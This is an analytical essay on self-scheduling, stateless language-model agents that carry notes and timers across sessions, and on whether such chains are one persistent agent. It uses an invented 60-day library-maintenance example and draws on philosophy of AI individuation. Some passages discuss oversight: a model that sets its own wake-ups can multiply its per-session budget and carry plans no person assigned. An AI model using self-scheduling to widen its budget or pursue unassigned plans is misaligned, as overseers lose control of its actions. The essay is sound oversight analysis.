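# Does a stateless model that schedules its own next session become a persistent agent?

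## How a model without memory is made to run again and again

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It keeps nothing between uses, so it can't draw on what a user typed yesterday unless somebody gives it that text again. Several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare, now offer or are testing systems that work around this by giving the model a timer and a place to write notes. When a session ends and the timer runs out, ordinary software starts the model again and gives it the notes. Vendors call the result an always-on, long-running or persistent agent. People disagree about whether such a system is one agent that continues over weeks or the same tool used many times, and the answer affects how they should test and supervise it.

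### What "stateless" means

Engineers call a program stateless when it holds no record of its earlier uses. In a language model, the output of one call depends on exactly three things:

$$y = f(w, x, r)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that stay fixed in use. The input, $x$, is all the text supplied for that one call. Random sampling, $r$, is needed because the model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software draws one. The function has no argument for what happened in earlier calls, so a second call can depend on the first only if $x$ includes something from the first.

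A model in a chat seems to remember what the user typed a minute ago because the chat software sends it the whole conversation with each new message. If a user asks for a joke and then asks why it is funny, the software sends the first question, the joke and the second question together, and the model reads them all from the start. Without the earlier messages, the model couldn't tell what "it" refers to. In *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call Claude models directly, Anthropic says to send the full history every time. It adds that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, so a developer can make up replies and the model will continue from them.

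Both Anthropic and OpenAI can now store the transcript on their own computers instead of the developer's, but the model still needs it as input, so this storage is not memory in the model. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", but lets the developer send the identifier of the previous response in place of the old text. It bills every earlier token in a series of linked responses as input, as one would expect if the model has to process them all again. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, and longer if the developer attaches them to a stored conversation. Anthropic is testing a similar feature, in which a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

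The developer crowecawcaw concludes in *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents* that a language model is a pure function and that any sense of history or growth is an illusion produced by the software around it. The first claim correctly describes a single call. It is much less clear whether "illusion" is the right word for what the software adds.

### From a call to a session

A call to the model produces only text. To let the model act, a developer wraps it in a harness, the ordinary software that builds its input, runs its tools, stores its notes and starts its sessions. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as running a test suite or opening a file, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. A single task can easily take dozens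 of calls. Each call is stateless, and the growing transcript carries information from one to the next.

AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime* describes how Anthropic divides Claude Managed Agents, the hosted service it launched in April 2026, into a log that the system only adds to, a harness that runs the loop, and a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) for the code that the model writes. In the first design, all of these shared one container, and when the container failed, the session was lost. After the split, the harness could replace a failed container from a standard recipe, and the work could continue because the log was intact.

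The harness can't keep a single transcript going for months because of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up, and that the model's performance worsens well before it does. Long tasks therefore have to be split into separate sessions, each of which starts blank. Osmani borrows Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Such a project could still make progress, but only if the engineers left each other decent notes.

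### One turn of the cycle

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers published in November, is frank that the name describes how the product feels to a user. The agent spends most of its time asleep, and "asleep" means that no model is running and the system is spending no tokens. In a system with a timer, one turn of the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. An event arrives. A timer has run out, a customer has written, or a background job has finished. This is the trigger.
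2. The harness opens a session. It builds the first input out of standing instructions, the saved notes and a description of the event.
3. The model works through tool calls, as above.
4. Before it stops, the system saves a record of what happened.
5. Somebody or something sets the next timer, unless an outside event is going to start the next session.
6. The session ends and the system sleeps.

Anthropic calls a stretch of work a "run" and uses "session" for the transcript in which the run takes place. Here, "session" covers both and means one stretch of model calls that share a transcript, from wake-up to stop.

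Anthropic lists five parts that a developer has to build around the model to get this cycle: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox through which the work reaches the user. The inbox is a durable list where sources write their events and from which a background worker takes them. If the sources called the agent directly, two events that arrived together could start two competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The inbox therefore helps keep the runs in a single series.

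Cloudflare, which rents out the computers that such systems run on, goes further and calls agents "durable identities, not always-on processes" in *Long-running agents*. It describes a long-running agent as one that exists continuously but runs intermittently. Cloudflare's platform puts an agent into hibernation after about two minutes of idleness. A web request, an email, a call from another program or a stored alarm then wakes the same named object, with the same database. This is commercially attractive because sleeping agents use no computing time. If 10,000 agents are each active one per cent of the time, only about 100 are running at any moment.

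"Identity" here means a name and a database. Cloudflare's instructions cover models from several companies, and an agent can keep its identity in this sense even if a different model answers each time it runs. This is a reasonable engineering use of the word, since the name and data do persist, but it settles less than it may seem to about whether the model becomes a persistent agent.

Cloudflare is also clear about what sleep destroys. Its running example is a project-manager agent that starts a 20-minute software build and hibernates. When the build finishes and wakes it, the original prompt, the tool call that was under way and the model's chain of thought have all gone from memory. Cloudflare offers three remedies:

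- Replay the whole stored conversation to the model.
- Save a short summary before sleeping, with what the agent was waiting for and what to do if the build passes or fails.
- Keep a structured plan, so that the model reads that it is on step 3 of 7 and that the result of that step has just come in. Cloudflare considers this the most robust for long work.

All three come down to putting text into the next input, as the formula says they must.

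### Who sets the alarm

A chain is a series of sessions in which each starts from something an earlier one left behind, such as notes, files, task lists, permissions or timers. Chains that look alike from outside can still differ a good deal in what starts the next session.

In the oldest arrangement, a person sets the schedule. OpenAI gives the example of a morning brief based on the previous day's work. The user writes the request and chooses a time, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs it then. Some of these automations return to the same conversation, so their runs form a chain, but the model doesn't choose when it runs.

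Outside events can also determine when the model runs. A routine in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start when a change lands in a code repository or when another program calls it. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into an always-on AI agent with new channels* reports on a related feature that passes test results, chat messages and monitoring alerts into a running copy of Claude Code while the user is away from the terminal.

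In the third arrangement, the one this report is about, the model schedules its own next session. Claude Code has a command, `/loop`, that repeats a request at an interval the user sets. If the user doesn't set one, then according to Anthropic's documentation Claude picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each round, shorter while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending, and the program prints the delay and the reason for it. The model can also end the loop. If a round finishes and the model has neither set a new wake-up nor stopped the loop, the software schedules a single fallback round about 20 minutes later, and if the model doesn't reschedule in that round either, the loop ends. The loop therefore continues only while the model keeps scheduling new rounds, for at most seven days, and the user can cancel it at any point.

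A chain is self-chained when the model itself decides whether, when or with what instructions a later session runs. Here "decides" means only that the model outputs a tool request containing a number, and the harness acts on that number. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes a simple mechanism in which the scheduler writes a row to a database and an alarm wakes the agent at the scheduled time. In Cloudflare's own examples, the developer's code calls the scheduler. The chain becomes self-chained once the developer gives the model that function as a tool. Letting the model set the number can still have significant effects, because a scheduled task can do anything a user's message can trigger, including sending email and changing data.

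The Decoder reported that an April 2026 update also let OpenAI's Codex schedule its own future tasks and wake up to continue them, "potentially across days or weeks" in OpenAI's words. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* describes wake-up calls that return Codex to the same conversation and can become more or less frequent as the task changes. In August, Gizmodo reported that a "Persistent mode" had been found in Codex's code. In this mode, Codex would keep working until the user put it to sleep and would create its own follow-up tasks.

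The commentary *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026) goes through the published instructions for that mode. Before each sleep, the model is to write down the goal, the recent status, the criteria for being finished and the time of the next check. That check is one to three minutes away for active work and later for slower work. Under these instructions, running persistently does not widen what the user has authorised. As of early September, OpenAI had not switched the mode on, so this is evidence about its design, not its behaviour.

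The same commentary suggests two questions for any product of this kind: who decides when the model next runs, and who decides what it does? The answers can differ. The commentary counts `/loop` among the products where a person decides both, and treats Persistent mode as the first attempt to leave both to the model. That fits `/loop` with a fixed interval, but other settings give the model part of the control. If the user sets no interval, Claude chooses when to run next, within limits, while the user still supplies the task. If the user also leaves out the task, Claude Code falls back on a standing instruction to continue unfinished work, look after the current set of proposed changes and tidy up, but to start nothing new outside that scope.

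### An agent that maintains a library for 60 days

In an invented example, a company puts a model in charge of a software library, a package of code that other programs depend on. Over 60 days and 90 sessions, the model fixes reported bugs, reviews changes that outsiders propose, and publishes new versions. At the end of each session it rewrites a note of at most 2,000 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words, and the harness discards the transcript. The model also schedules its next session, between one hour and seven days ahead, and no person starts a session after the first.

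The sessions are 16 hours apart on average. The limits would have allowed anything from about 9 sessions (one a week) to 1,440 (one an hour), and the model's choices resulted in 90.

Suppose that in session 12 the model finds that an old function is unsafe. It writes in the note that the function should be removed but that users need a month's warning, and it publishes the warning. In sessions 13 to 56 the model works on other things and copies the line about the function into each new note. In session 57 the month is up, and the model removes the function.

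On one reading, this is the work of a single continuing agent that formed a plan, waited, and carried it out. Someone who looked only at session 57 couldn't explain why the function disappeared that day. The sleep between sessions is then a way to save money, much as Cloudflare presents it.

On the other reading, the sessions were 90 separate uses of a tool. In session 57 the model followed a written instruction, as it would have if a human colleague had written it, and it could not recall session 12. If anything persisted between sessions, it was the note in a text file and the timer in a scheduler. Without those, crowecawcaw argues, the model is a function from text to text.

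Neither side need dispute a single fact about the mechanism. They may still come down differently on three practical judgements:

- Whether the system counts as a tool or an agent. Session 57 alone looks like a competent response to one instruction. The 90 together look like a project that somebody is running.
- Whether the system is short-sighted. A developer might argue that the model is indifferent to anything beyond the current session and is therefore safe from long schemes. The argument has to cope with a note that carried a plan across 45 sessions.
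- What to test, monitor and hold within limits: the session or the whole chain. Say the company lets each session spend up to $20 on computing. Over 90 sessions that comes to $1,800. The model also sets its own wake-ups, so it controls how often the allowance renews, and at one session an hour the same rule would permit $28,800.

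## What passes between sessions, and whether that makes the whole system stateful

The 2,000-token note is the obvious thing that one session of the library system leaves for the next, but the model also leaves changed code, a public warning to users and a timer. Its permissions also stay in force unless the company withdraws them.

### An inventory of carried state

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on systems of this kind. It defines an agent as always-on if the agent's behaviour depends on state it accumulated before the current prompt or task. Like the vendors' definitions, this one doesn't require the agent to run continuously, and an agent that never stops but wipes everything between requests doesn't qualify. The definition requires that someone can recover the same agent after an interruption, that the agent has durable state of its own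 that it can change, and that it uses that state in later action, so state that nothing ever reads doesn't count.

They sort what persists into three layers. The first is object state, which the agent carries forward, such as facts, skills, open tasks and the conditions for waking up. The second is a "governance envelope" around each item, which covers who authorised it, where it applies, where it came from and how to undo it, as well as permissions and credentials. The third is external commitments, which are effects already made in the world, like a payment or a sent message. These are not internal state, but somebody has to be able to trace them back to the state that led to them.

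For the library system, the inventory looks roughly like this:

| Carried state | Who writes it | Who or what reads it | Can anyone erase it? | What depends on it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | The model, at the end of each session | The model, in the next session's first input | Yes, though the same information may survive elsewhere | Whether a plan outlives the session that made it |
| Task ledger (open tasks and their status) | The model, as part of the note; in other systems, the harness | The model, and sometimes a program that blocks wrong steps | Yes | Which work resumes, and whether any of it happens twice |
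| Files | The model and outside contributors | Later sessions, and users' programs | Only partly, since version history keeps old copies | What is left to fix |
| Permissions and credentials | The company | The harness | The company can revoke them | Whether a request to publish a release has any effect |
| Commitments to others | The model, by publishing the warning | Users of the library | No; the model can only publish a correction | What users expect to happen, and when |
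| Timers | The model, between one hour and seven days ahead | The scheduler | Yes, until they go off | Whether and when there is a next session |

The model may never see the permissions or the timers, because the harness acts on them. Suppose that on day 20 the company withdraws permission to publish releases. In session 57 the model could receive the same input and produce the same request as it would have otherwise, but the release would not go out. So an inventory of only the text in the prompt will miss some of the state that matters.

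Products vary a lot in who writes the notes. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten memory systems and finds four arrangements. Some systems build no memory and keep the whole history in the prompt. Others use fixed code to cut the history into searchable pieces. In a third group, a model extracts facts or summaries, but only at points the developer chose. In the last group (A-Mem, Letta and MIRIX), the model itself decides when to write and can change old records. With Letta, Omri and colleagues had to cap the number of tool calls because smaller models would otherwise issue hundreds of duplicate memory requests. The library system is closest to this last group, although its harness requires one note per session.

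Carried state is hard to erase. Ding and colleagues point out that deleting a record also requires updating its summaries, its search index, any cached prompts and whatever else the system derived from it. In the library example, someone could delete the line about the old function from the note, but the plan to remove the function would survive in the published warning. Restoring an earlier copy of the store doesn't undo commitments either. After a restart, a model tends to word its requests slightly differently, so an outside service may treat a repeated payment as a new one and charge twice. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, but only 66 deal with forgetting and 27 with rolling back. The gap is large, though the survey is selective and doesn't cover the whole field.

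The survey also lists what a well-kept record would contain besides its content: the authority behind it, its scope, its origin, a time stamp, whether it may change, how to undo what it caused, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a commitment to act. Most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. I think this is the inventory's most useful warning. In session 57 of the example, the model reads a line about removing a function, and the line doesn't show whether the library's owner ordered the removal or the model came up with it in an earlier session.

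### From a function to a state machine

With the fixed weights and the random draw left out, the formula for a single call is $y = f(x)$. Now add a store $m$ and treat a whole session as one step:

$$(y_t, m_{t+1}) = F(x_t, m_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the outside input to session $t$, such as a bug report, and $m_t$ is the state carried into that session. The system's actions during the session are $y_t$, and the state it leaves for the next one is $m_{t+1}$. The function $F$ covers both the model's calls, each of which computes $f$, and everything else the harness does in the session.

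Computer scientists call a system of this form a state machine. Its behaviour depends on its present input and on a state that earlier steps have shaped, so it can respond differently to the same input after a different history. Putting the random draw back in changes little, except that $F$ then gives probabilities for what happens next instead of a single outcome.

Two steps of the library example show the store at work. For brevity, $m$ is just the note and the timer:

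- Session 12, on day 7: $x_{12}$ is the current code, and the note in $m_{12}$ has nothing about the old function. The model finds that the function is unsafe. $y_{12}$ is the published warning, and $m_{13}$ contains a new line, "remove the old function on day 37", along with the next wake-up time.
- Session 13: $x_{13}$ is a bug report. $y_{13}$ is a fix for the bug, which has nothing to do with the old function. The model copies the line into $m_{14}$ and sets another timer.

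The line then stays in the notes until session 57. The function $f$ is the same in all of these sessions. Given the same $x_{57}$ but an $m_{57}$ without the line, the model would probably have spent the session on something else.

The timer makes this state machine slightly unusual because $m_{t+1}$ includes the time of step $t+1$. In the textbook case, the machine doesn't control when inputs arrive.

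*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a more general definition, in which an "agentic machine" consists of a set of states, a function that turns a state into a prompt, and a harness function that takes the state and the model's reply and either returns the next state or stops. O'Connor writes that the harness gives the model "the appearance of statefulness". The model does only appear stateful, but the system as a whole is stateful, because the machine's definition includes states.

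So the system is stateful, even though the model isn't. Statefulness is a weak condition, since a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked also meets it. The library system has far more states than a turnstile (if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{10{,}000}$ possible notes of 2,000 tokens), but the number is still finite.

### What a store adds to computing power

Besides letting a model resume earlier work, a store can change what the system can compute, as Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*.

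A model that always gives the same output for the same input, and takes in text of limited length, is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. There are problems that no such machine can solve for inputs of every size. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, adds an unlimited tape that it can read and write. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can, given the right program on its tape.

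Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to an external dictionary of named values. The model served as the processor and the dictionary as the memory. Each cycle goes like this:

1. A small program fetches the next prompt from a dictionary entry named "op" and fills in stored values where the prompt refers to them.
2. The model produces a short string of assignments.
3. The program finds the assignments by simple pattern matching and stores the new values, including a new value for "op".
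4. The cycle repeats until "op" contains the word "halt".

Because of the third step, the model's output determines which prompt it gets next. This is similar to, but more limited than, a session writing instructions for its successor.

Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state of a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, if the tape shows 0, the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state B. The prompts cover 29 distinct cases (15 times 2, less one because state F ignores the symbol), and the model produced the correct string in all of them. Each cycle matches one step of the Turing machine, so the match holds for a computation of any length. Schuurmans never changed the weights, and kept the surrounding program too simple to be universal on its own.

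A year later, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, conceded that the pattern matching weakened the first result because it did some of the model's work, so they removed it. In their setup, software appends the model's output to the end of one long string while the context window slides along it. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. The string does the job of the earlier dictionary, since most of it can lie outside the window at any moment.

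Both proofs are about what is possible in principle. They require unlimited memory and a model that always picks its most likely token. The 2023 version also didn't work with every model Schuurmans tried, and the one that did work could not reliably handle an "if, then, else" instruction. A library system whose only store was a 2,000-token note would not be universal, but one that could write unlimited files might be.

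More importantly for the dispute, a system can be universal without being an agent. Schuurmans first tried to build the proof on Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. Rule 110 is also universal, in a slightly weaker sense, and few people would think a row of cells has a project. In the 2023 proof itself, the model has no discretion, because a table fixes the one correct output for each case.

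However, the result does imply that a stateless function, with suitable software around it, can in principle do whatever a persistent agent does, provided that what the agent does is computable. This rules out one argument from the other side, that no amount of surrounding software would be enough. Whether a given system actually does what a persistent agent does is an empirical question.

### The case for a series of tool calls

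A sceptic can accept all of this and still see only a series of tool calls. Between sessions, nothing exists that could want the next one to happen or mind if it didn't. If the company deletes the timer on day 20, the project stops. A file preserves the plan, a scheduler starts the next session and the harness controls access, and nobody thinks a file or a scheduler wants anything. The sceptic concludes that the continuity belongs to the harness, and that we can explain why the function disappeared without supposing there was an agent with a month-long plan.

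Eric Drexler suggests in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that people find this hard to accept because every intelligence they have known evolved biologically, which has shaped their intuitions about what intelligence is. A more mundane reason for scepticism is that most products marketed as AI agents are largely ordinary deterministic code, with a few steps that use a language model, according to HumanLayer's developer guide *12 Factor Agents*.

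In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) provide the best experimental support I know of for crediting the harness. They gave models a procurement project whose steps depended on each other. A simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some, and mentioned finished ones again to see whether the model would repeat them. In one condition, a gate outside the model kept track of each step and refused any action that broke the rules. They then replaced the model's decisions with a policy that had no memory and tried to carry out every request. Behind a gate that had the correct plan, this policy scored a perfect 1.00, so all of the apparent skill at keeping track of a long project was in the gate.

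But this kind of gate can only block actions. In the library example, it could have stopped the model from removing the function too early, but it couldn't have produced the plan to remove it. The harness let that plan carry over between sessions, but the plan came from the model, which first output it in session 12 and kept it in the note 45 times.

O'Connor gives the model more control. Ordinarily, the harness has a fixed rule for what to include in the next call. O'Connor replaced this rule with a short program that the model writes and the harness runs, and the program alone determines what the next call receives. Existing models could work this way without special training. Each of the six tested solved at least 12 of 32 tasks in a command-line benchmark, though several models' runs often ended in errors. GPT-5.4's programs mainly dropped old tool results, and the model used about a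 quarter as many tokens as it did in OpenAI's Codex.

The sceptic can reply that a program outside the model still has to run the code and keep the text. O'Connor grants this, and also that a developer could have written any program the model writes. The remaining difference is who wrote it. The claim that "the continuity belongs to the harness" is therefore true of some designs but does not follow from statelessness.

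### Wholes, parts and a backup script

The sceptic's argument also has a logical gap. A whole can have properties that none of its parts has, so showing that no part of the system wants anything between calls doesn't show that the system wants nothing. Memory is an example. A NOR gate, one of the simplest components in a computer, has no memory, because its output depends only on its present inputs. But two NOR gates connected so that each feeds the other will hold a single bit for as long as the power is on.

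This leaves the question of what to count as the whole system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews memory and other functions that developers have moved out of the model. The researchers treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as "a design choice" that affects performance. They borrow the idea from philosophers who hold that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, but they explicitly don't commit to the philosophy. That is sensible for an engineer, but it means that drawing the boundary around the model, the notes and the timer can't by itself prove that there is an agent inside.

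A backup script gives the sceptic a good answer. Every night, a short program reads a log file to find the time of the last backup, copies the files that have changed since then, and adds a line to the log. If it also schedules its own next run, sooner when many files have changed, it fits the formula, with the log and the timer as $m$. Except that it has no language model, it seems to meet all three of the conditions that Ding and colleagues set for an always-on agent. Yet hardly anyone would call it an agent in a sense that should worry a safety team.

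I think the sceptic has the better argument. State and a self-set timer are not enough to make a system an agent. The survey's definition distinguishes persistent from non-persistent systems among those already assumed to be agents, so it was never meant to establish agency.

The library system still differs from a backup script in what its saved text can lead it to do. The script's log can affect when the script runs and which files it copies, and a programmer can list these effects in advance by reading the code. The library's note is in ordinary language and can contain nearly anything, including a task that no person assigned, and the model may act on it with any tool it has permission to use. Whether that difference amounts to agency depends on the criteria used, such as whether the system pursues a goal by other means when the usual ones fail.

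### Removing one part at a time

Much of this argument is about where the continuity is. A developer can investigate that directly by copying the whole system at some point, say just before session 30, changing one part of one copy, and letting both versions run. Random sampling will make even two unchanged copies diverge, so each version needs several runs. These need to happen in a test environment where the copies can't publish anything.

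Merely finding a plan in the notes is not enough, because a model can read its state and ignore it. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They kept the model and the task the same and changed only how the record of finished and cancelled steps reached the model. For Qwen3-235B, an open model, working without step-by-step reasoning, the share of projects with no mistakes was:

| How the record reached the model | Projects with no mistakes |
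|---|---|
| Only as part of the conversation so far | 0.38 |
| An accurate checklist with every message | 0.55 |
| An explicit instruction each time, such as "already done" | 0.84 |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refused wrong actions | 0.98 |

In one case the model wrote that the checklist already marked a step as done, then repeated the step. A list that the model kept for itself worked better than the accurate checklist, although the accurate checklist did better on another benchmark. Each project took place within one long conversation, so the figures may not carry over to notes that pass between sessions.

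The most direct test is to delete the notes. If the function is still there on day 60, the plan depended on the note. If the model removes it on day 37 anyway, the result is ambiguous, because the note may have made no difference or the model may have found the published warning and worked out the plan again. To tell these apart, the developer has to delete the warning in the test copy as well. The backup script also behaves differently without its log, and would presumably copy every file again. A positive result therefore shows that the behaviour depends on the stored record, but is not by itself evidence of agency.

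The second test replaces the self-set timer with a fixed one. A session every 16 hours gives the same 90 sessions over 60 days. If the library ends up in much the same condition, the model's control over the timer did little except save money. But if the model had been waking an hour after each release to check for faults, a faulty release could stay up for most of a day on the fixed schedule. That difference would show that choosing the times was part of how the system worked.

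Finally, the developer can keep the notes and the timer but swap the model. If a different model reads the note and removes the function on day 37, the text alone was enough to continue the plan. If it treats the function as harmless and drops the line, the plan also depended on dispositions in the first model's weights, which an inventory of the store would not show. Zhang and colleagues saw both patterns when they compared a weaker and a stronger model. The two models' results were nearly the same with the gate in place, but the stronger model did better when they had only text to go on. A developer who wants a chain to survive a change of model would therefore do well to put its essential limits in the harness and retest whatever remains in the notes.

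## Whether a chain of sessions is one continuing thing

If a different model can read the note and still remove the function on day 37, something other than the model has lasted since session 12. Philosophers have argued over much the same puzzle in ordinary chats, where a user has a strong impression of talking to someone for an hour although a separate computation produces each reply. They call the question of which of a language model's many computations belong to one mind, or at least to one mind-like thing, the individuation problem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that even someone who thinks a model's "beliefs" are only a useful fiction faces this problem, because the fiction has to be about something.

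### Five candidates

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversational memory. He gets there by ruling out the model, the hardware and something he calls a virtual instance. A further candidate comes from Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, who defend the character, the person-like thing with stable dispositions that a model simulates. In the library example the candidates fare quite differently:

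| Candidate | What it is | Does it last from session 12 to session 57? | Does it survive a change of model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and the architecture | Yes, but so it does for every other customer | No |
| Hardware instance | A particular machine running the model | Almost certainly not | No |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines | No, it ends with the transcript | No |
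| Thread | A series of instances, each of which receives the history of the one before | Not on the strict definition, since only a note passes | Yes |
| Character | A stable pattern of apparent beliefs and aims | Yes, if the note and the weights keep it stable | Yes, if the new model is similar enough |

Beckmann and Butlin set out Chalmers's reasons. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change as a conversation goes on, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. For example, the weights used to maintain the library may also be in use at the same moment to write a wedding speech for someone else. Hardware is no better a candidate, because a data centre in New York may handle one step of a conversation and one in Texas the next, while each machine serves many conversations at once. The virtual instance avoids these problems,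 but some services switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a quick model to one that reasons at length, and a user wouldn't normally say that a new interlocutor had replaced the first.

Chalmers therefore defines a thread by the conversational history passed between instances. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition, in which one instance is the successor of another if the system routes the earlier one's conversational history, including the latest input and output, to the later one as its context. A thread is a series of instances, each the successor of the previous one, and it includes each instance only for the time that instance spends on one step of the conversation. Chalmers describes succession as "roughly a 'memory' relation".

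The calls within one session of the library system form a thread, because each receives the whole transcript so far. But session 13 receives a note instead of session 12's history, so under a strict reading of the definition it isn't a successor, and the 60 days contain 90 threads. A Codex wake-up that returns to the same conversation is a successor, at least while the system can still supply the full history. Two products that look alike to their owners can therefore differ in whether their sessions form one thread.

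One could loosen the definition so that a successor need only receive some memories from its predecessor. That seems to fit the spirit of the idea, but there is no obvious minimum for how much must be passed on. Under a loose enough standard, two strangers who work from the same to-do list would count as one continuing thing.

### How much passes between two steps

Congdon thinks that threads are too coarse even for chats. Many current models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's sub-networks, so different weights can produce neighbouring words. Congdon also expects, without having tried it, that a developer could alternate GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet token by token and still get coherent text. If so, coherent text is poor evidence that a single thing produced it. Congdon proposes that threads exist at most at the level of single tokens.

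Beckmann and Butlin reach nearly the opposite conclusion by looking inside the model. For every token it processes, a language model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which the software caches. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier positions and draws on the matching values. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions). Each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of about 8 million. In mixture-of-experts models, switching between experts doesn't break the links, since all tokens share the same attention layers. Beckmann and Butlin take this to be a much richer connection than a transcript could provide, and conclude that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread, even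 where a conversation changes model.

One weakness of the argument is that the weights and the text together determine the cache, apart from small numerical differences. If the harness throws the cache away and sends the whole transcript again, the same model rebuilds practically the same numbers. So the 8 million numbers are the result of one model processing the conversation, and they add no information about it. Beckmann and Butlin could still say that this processing, not the information it started from, makes a mind continuous.

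Either way, the gap between two library sessions is a much bigger break than the gap between two replies in a chat. The next session doesn't have the old transcript, so it can't rebuild the old cache and instead builds a new one from the note. Anyone who agrees with Beckmann and Butlin should count 90 virtual instances, very weakly connected to each other.

### Birch's doctors

In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates for a persisting interlocutor. He argues that a conversation of ten exchanges might run on ten implementations of a model in ten data centres, and that nothing except the text is present throughout. He calls users' feeling that a friend or assistant has been there all along the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

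Birch's best-known argument is an analogy with medicine. When he was growing up in Britain, a patient saw the same family doctor every time. Now it is usually a different one, and only the medical notes connect the appointments. Suppose a doctor told a patient who disliked this that the problem was solved, because from now on the next doctor would get a full transcript of each appointment and would therefore be the same doctor. No patient would accept that, because reading a transcript doesn't turn the next doctor into the previous one, however well informed it makes them.

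Birch also considers whether a later step might rebuild an earlier step's beliefs and desires from the text. He replies that the rebuilt states would probably differ a lot, since the model's internal state at one step does little to determine its state at the next. That standard is too strict, because something can persist without its earlier states determining its later ones. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two walks hasn't settled in advance which one to take, but is still the same person when they go for the walk.

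Birch concedes that if a single standalone model handled the whole conversation, the model itself would be a second source of continuity, in addition to the transcript. Keeling and Street also read him as allowing that one model instance could sustain a psychologically continuous character. Birch's case is therefore weaker for a company that runs the library system on an open model on its own machine than for one that rents a model from a large vendor, even if the two systems keep identical notes and remove the same function on the same day.

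### Relation R

The main reply to Birch uses the work of Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people care too much about identity. Parfit distinguished two relations between a person at one time and at another:

- **Connectedness** is the holding of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience, keeping a belief or carrying out an earlier intention. It comes in degrees.
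- **Continuity** is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being 8, but she remembers being 60, at 60 she remembered being 40, and so on.

Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Parfit held that any cause counts as the right kind. If a machine destroyed a traveller's body on Earth and built an exact replica on Mars, the replica would be R-related to the traveller, which Parfit considered about as good as ordinary survival. On this view, it would hardly matter that a conversation moves from Vancouver to Virginia.

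Keeling and Street use this to draw the opposite conclusion from the doctor analogy. The two doctors lack continuity because they are different people with different memories and habits, whatever the transcript contains. But two running copies of a model are functional duplicates. If the second doctor had exactly the first one's memories and dispositions, it would be much more natural to say that the second continued the first. Keeling and Street add that exact duplication may not be necessary, because a sufficiently similar model could also continue a character.

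According to Congdon, Chalmers also sympathises with the psychological view of identity, and illustrates the choice with the television series *Severance*, in which a person's work self and home self share a body but not their memories. On a physical view there is one person, and on a psychological view there may be two. The weights are like the shared body, since they serve both the library's chain and another company's.

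Parfit's distinction gives a surprisingly clear picture of the library system. Suppose that each note has 40 lines and that every session replaces a tenth of them at random. Any two notes in a row share 90 per cent of their lines, so there is strong overlap at every step. Between the note that session 12 writes and the one that session 57 reads, there are 44 rewrites, and the expected share of original lines still left is

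$$0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$$

or less than one line out of 40. Judged by the notes alone, there is a good deal of continuity between sessions 12 and 57 and almost no connectedness. The line about the function survives only because each session chooses to copy it. The chain could thus forget nearly everything about its own past and still keep hold of one plan.

### Characters as real patterns

A supporter of Relation R has to assume that there are psychological states to connect, and Birch could object that this assumption is in dispute. Keeling and Street defend the assumption with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete listing of the data. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to predict its behavior efficiently, accurately and robustly.

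They test this on two cases where the answer should be no. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. If two castaways separately predicted the ball's behaviour from what Wilson wanted, nothing in that behaviour would make their predictions agree, and physics already predicts it well. Characters in Dungeons & Dragons are a harder case, because another player can often predict what a bard or a queen will do from the character's desires. But the players' own minds explain the same events, and also explain what happens when someone breaks character, so there is no need to suppose that the characters have minds too.

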